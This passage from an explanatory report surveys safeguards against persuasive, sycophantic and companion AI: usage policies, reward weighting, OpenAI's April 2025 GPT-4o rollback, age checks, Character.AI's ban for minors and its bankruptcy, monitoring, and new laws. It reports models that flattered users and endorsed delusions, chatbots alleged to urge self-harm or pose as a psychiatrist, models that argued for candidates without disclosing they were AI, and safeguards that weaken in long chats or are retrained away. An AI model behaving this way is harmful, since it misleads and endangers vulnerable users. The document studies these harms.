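OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's products to manipulate or deceive others or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The banned uses include scams, impersonation, lobbying, election interference and political campaigning. The policies also forbid suggesting that the AI holds a professional licence.

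OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will give. It may not use ChatGPT to decide which voter gets which message, run a chatbot that talks to the public, or write individual messages to voters. The ban on individual messages applies even if a human checks each one. If the street closure in Ines's town went to a ballot, the policy would let her use ChatGPT to prepare for a public meeting, but not to write a different letter to each neighbour.

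OpenAI's stated reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. The ban on campaign chatbots covers the format that moved opinions most in the UK experiments. But a charity collecting petition signatures may fall outside the definition, although the separate ban on lobbying might apply. The rules cover only what users do, so they don't address any leaning in the model's ordinary answers, such as the one Frantzi and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

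In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its ban on all campaign and lobbying content with a narrower ban on political uses that are deceptive or disruptive or that target particular voters.

A written rule stops only people who obey it and people the company catches. Commercial models argued for candidates and policies when researchers instructed them to, and in the scam study none of 300 answers from three such models disclosed that they came from an AI. The models did not refuse, though a company might have closed a real campaign's account later. Nobody seems to have estimated how many campaigners or scammers the rules deter.

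### Training against flattery

Developers also try to change how the model behaves with everyone. They write down the behaviour they want, which OpenAI does in a document called the Model Spec, and then reward replies that match it during post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores each reply on several signals at once, such as whether it is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. In simplified form,

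total score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose for training to produce it.

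### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse.

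OpenAI has said that it was wrong to launch the update despite some expert testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, which is much quicker than retraining a model. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a great many people even in a few days.

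Outside reports support OpenAI's description of the fault. According to VentureBeat (2025), many users had complained that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. The explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, to give more weight to testers' impressions and to offer some users an early trial version. It also said it would judge feedback by users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is the right target if short-term ratings are misleading, as they were in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it takes much longer to measure.

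In October 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health professionals. It estimated that, in ordinary use, replies to emotionally reliant users now broke its guidelines about 80% less often. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers to difficult messages showing emotional reliance with GPT-4o's found 42% fewer bad ones. Both figures come from OpenAI, and they cover different conversations and different older models. The clinicians disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases, so the measured improvement depends partly on whose judgement the company uses.

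Changing a model can upset the people who like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### How far training has helped

Withdrawing one update did not solve the wider problem. Later in 2025, Cheng and colleagues still found that flattery was common across 11 models. That December, Anthropic reported that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than an older one on its own tests for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Both companies' results show that training can change a model's replies, at least by their own measures, but not that users became less dependent or less sure of mistaken beliefs.

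In Google's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro not to deceive anyone. It used far fewer manipulative techniques in policy conversations but changed opinions about as much. Developers could therefore probably train manipulation out of a model without making it less persuasive, but this safeguard would probably not limit the model's influence on people's opinions.

### Labels and break reminders

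An AI label is the easiest product safeguard to add. Character.AI, for example, displays a notice in its chats that the character is not a real person. In most of the labelling experiments, such a notice hardly weakened persuasion. Telling people about the attempt to persuade them did weaken it, but ordinary notices don't include this information.

A label may also do little for someone attached to a companion chatbot, since people grieve for characters they know are artificial. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the health effects of technology, argued in 2026 that repeated reminders that their confidant is not real could even distress isolated users. Nobody has tested this in a trial.

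Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a message during long sessions asking whether it is a good time for a break. Character.AI introduced a notification after an hour of use. There is little evidence on whether these reminders shorten conversations. They also target the length of a single session, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people became attached through sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, so a reminder after an hour would never have appeared.

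### Checking users' ages

Companies can ask for a date of birth, estimate someone's age from how they use the product, or require proof such as an identity document. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that US children's privacy law has long allowed companies to accept the age users give.

Several companies now restrict what minors can use. Koh's *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter filters, on 19 August 2026, and automatically moves registered users to it if its system judges that they are under 18. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would cut off teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had a revised version. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that this included people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software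 identified as minors. Affected users could still use Meta's general assistant.

Age estimation misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service then restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted users are adults, and 10,000 minors keep full access. A stricter setting would catch more minors but flag more adults, who would have to prove their age.

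Proof of age creates a different problem, because the company or a contractor then holds sensitive documents. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific, documented harms.

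### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, where users create and talk to characters, has gone further than most. In October 2025, after several families sued it over the deaths or injuries of teenagers, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would limit them to two hours a day at first and reduce this over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. To identify users under 18, the company combined its own age model with outside services such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

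The restriction took effect on 25 November 2025, according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. In the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), a company spokesperson described it as covering users "in the U.S." and said the company had gone much further than the law required. The regulator's listing is evidence that the restriction also applied elsewhere.

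In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general told a court that Character.AI's ban on chat for minors was inadequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that people can get around it, and that it leaves out Stories, the company's interactive fiction feature. They added that the ban is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. By March 2025, people had opened 21.6 million US accounts, and about a tenth of these listed an age under 18. The states think the company probably classed many other minors as adults, because it had no adequate age checks until late 2025.

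These claims come from officials in a dispute with the company, but the first objection applies to any age-based limit, because a minor who gave a false date of birth and whom the software misses keeps the adult product. There are no public figures on how many minors the ban reached, how many moved to other apps, or whether they were better off.

The ban also removed things that teenagers valued. Researchers analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 in Character.AI's official online community and found that many of these users turned to the characters for comfort, and some wrote long stories with them. Of those users, 59% had made their own characters. The researchers argue in Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* that the ban ended this creative use along with dangerous use. People who post in a fan community are probably more enthusiastic than most users, so the study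 is better evidence of what some teenagers lost than of how many did.

Character.AI's legal problems continued after the ban. Kentucky sued it in January 2026 over its chatbots' conduct. According to Reuters' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*, the state quotes chatbots that advised users in 2025 to starve or cut themselves, though the circumstances of those chats are unclear. Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled several families' lawsuits. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

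On 2 December the company named the winning bidder for its platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer, though adults' accounts and chat histories will. If the states are right about the misclassified accounts, the buyer would also receive the private conversations of teenagers whom the company took for adults. The sale still needed court approval, and the company expected to complete it at the end of December.

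### Monitoring and account bans

Companies scan conversations with software, send some of the suspicious ones to human reviewers and close accounts that break the rules. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. In February 2026 it announced that it had banned more accounts, including some run by romance scammers and influence operations. Some had posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

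Only the developer has reported these figures, and they count only the misuse it found, so a larger number next year could mean more misuse or better detection. Banned operators can open new accounts or move to another model. Monitoring also works poorly when a scammer uses ChatGPT only to polish messages and sends them through another app, because OpenAI sees only the text the scammer pastes in.

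Companies also monitor for people in danger, and the numbers are much larger. Transformer cites OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still held among the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, it would be 1.8 million people a week. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users would add 1.2 million false alarms. Human reviewers could not read all of these conversations, so most help has to come from the model's reply, which can include the number of a crisis line.

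In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general proposed something closer to a product recall. They asked 13 companies to warn users about sycophantic and delusional replies and to notify people who had received harmful ones, according to *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies*, from the New York Attorney General's Office. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, for example, OpenAI could have written to people the model had encouraged to act on a delusion.

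### What the law requires

Some safeguards that began as company choices are now legal duties in several places.

| Law | In force since | Main duties for chat products |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploitation of age, disability or hardship, that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Tell users at the start and at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human; have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
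| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human; publish a suicide-prevention procedure; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual content from them |
| China's rules on human-like services | 15 July 2026 | Tell users they are talking to AI; guard against dependence; protect minors |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Inform people that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious |

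China's internet regulator published a draft of its rules in December 2025. The draft went further than the American laws by requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and intervention when a user showed signs of dependence. The code of practice that accompanies the EU act also asks makers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation as a risk to society.

In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California injured users can sue. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This would give outsiders a figure that companies have rarely had to publish, although it wouldn't show whether the referrals helped.

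Some of the legal duties fit the evidence better than others. Reminders every three hours would miss short daily sessions, and telling users they are talking to an AI does little to reduce persuasion. The EU ban on manipulation targets the harm more directly, but a regulator would have to prove both that the system distorted someone's behavior and that harm was likely. The ban probably wouldn't cover an ordinary political conversation that shifts someone's view by 10 points.

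Legislators are likely to add to these rules. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and warns that companies will face requirements that differ from state to state. State officials also rely on older consumer laws. In 2026 a coalition led by New York and California began investigating whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

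### Models that other people can retrain

Usage rules, monitoring and bans depend on the developer running the model. Once people can download a model, they can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts. Researchers retrained a small version of Llama to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

Training an open model on a closed model's replies can also pass on the closed model's capabilities. OpenAI now forbids using its models' replies to train competing models, and warns that doing so can transfer abilities without the safeguards. The rule works only against people OpenAI can identify and is willing to sue or cut off.

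Laws on companion apps apply to whoever runs the service, even if the operator has built it on a downloaded model, but they are of little use against a scam compound abroad.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Screening tools missed the romance scams in the study by Gressel and colleagues partly because each message looked harmless by itself. A filter could read the whole conversation instead, but this takes more computation. If it reread everything after each turn, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns of text in a 50-turn chat, compared with 50 if it read each turn once. Checking after every tenth turn would reduce this to 150, but the filter could notice a problem up to nine turns late. Following someone over months of separate chats is harder still, and requires the company to keep and analyse very private records.

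The safeguards trained into a model can also weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. It explained that a model might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's guidelines. This resembles the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured. The people who talk longest may also most need the safeguards.

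### Pressure to keep users engaged

Safeguards against dependence require a company to discourage some of its most active customers. Users rate flattery highly, and the most effective manipulative reply to a user's goodbye doesn't seem to drive users away from the product, so a company guided by ratings and cancellations would tend to adopt both. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI deliberately put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing, which the company disputes.

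Lawsuits give companies a reason to add safeguards. Character.AI introduced its ban while several families were suing it, and when it went bankrupt it cited legal and regulatory problems as well as high costs. Its case may persuade other companies that careless design is expensive. But the threat of a lawsuit is strongest where the harm is visible and severe, such as a teenager's death. People are unlikely to sue because they became slightly lonelier or slightly more certain that they were right in a quarrel.

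### What strict rules take away

A ban on campaign chatbots hurts groups with little money most. A political party can pay staff to write to voters or build a system on a downloaded model, but the volunteers on either side of Ines's street closure may have neither the money nor the skills. They also can't offer residents an honest chatbot to answer questions about the plan, because the rule applies to every public campaign chatbot. OpenAI grants exceptions to some partners, but such groups are unlikely to get one.

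A model that withholds comfort may also harm people. Some users of companion chatbots say the conversations kept them from suicide. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, more people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version than to the others, and coldness did not measurably improve emotional or social health.
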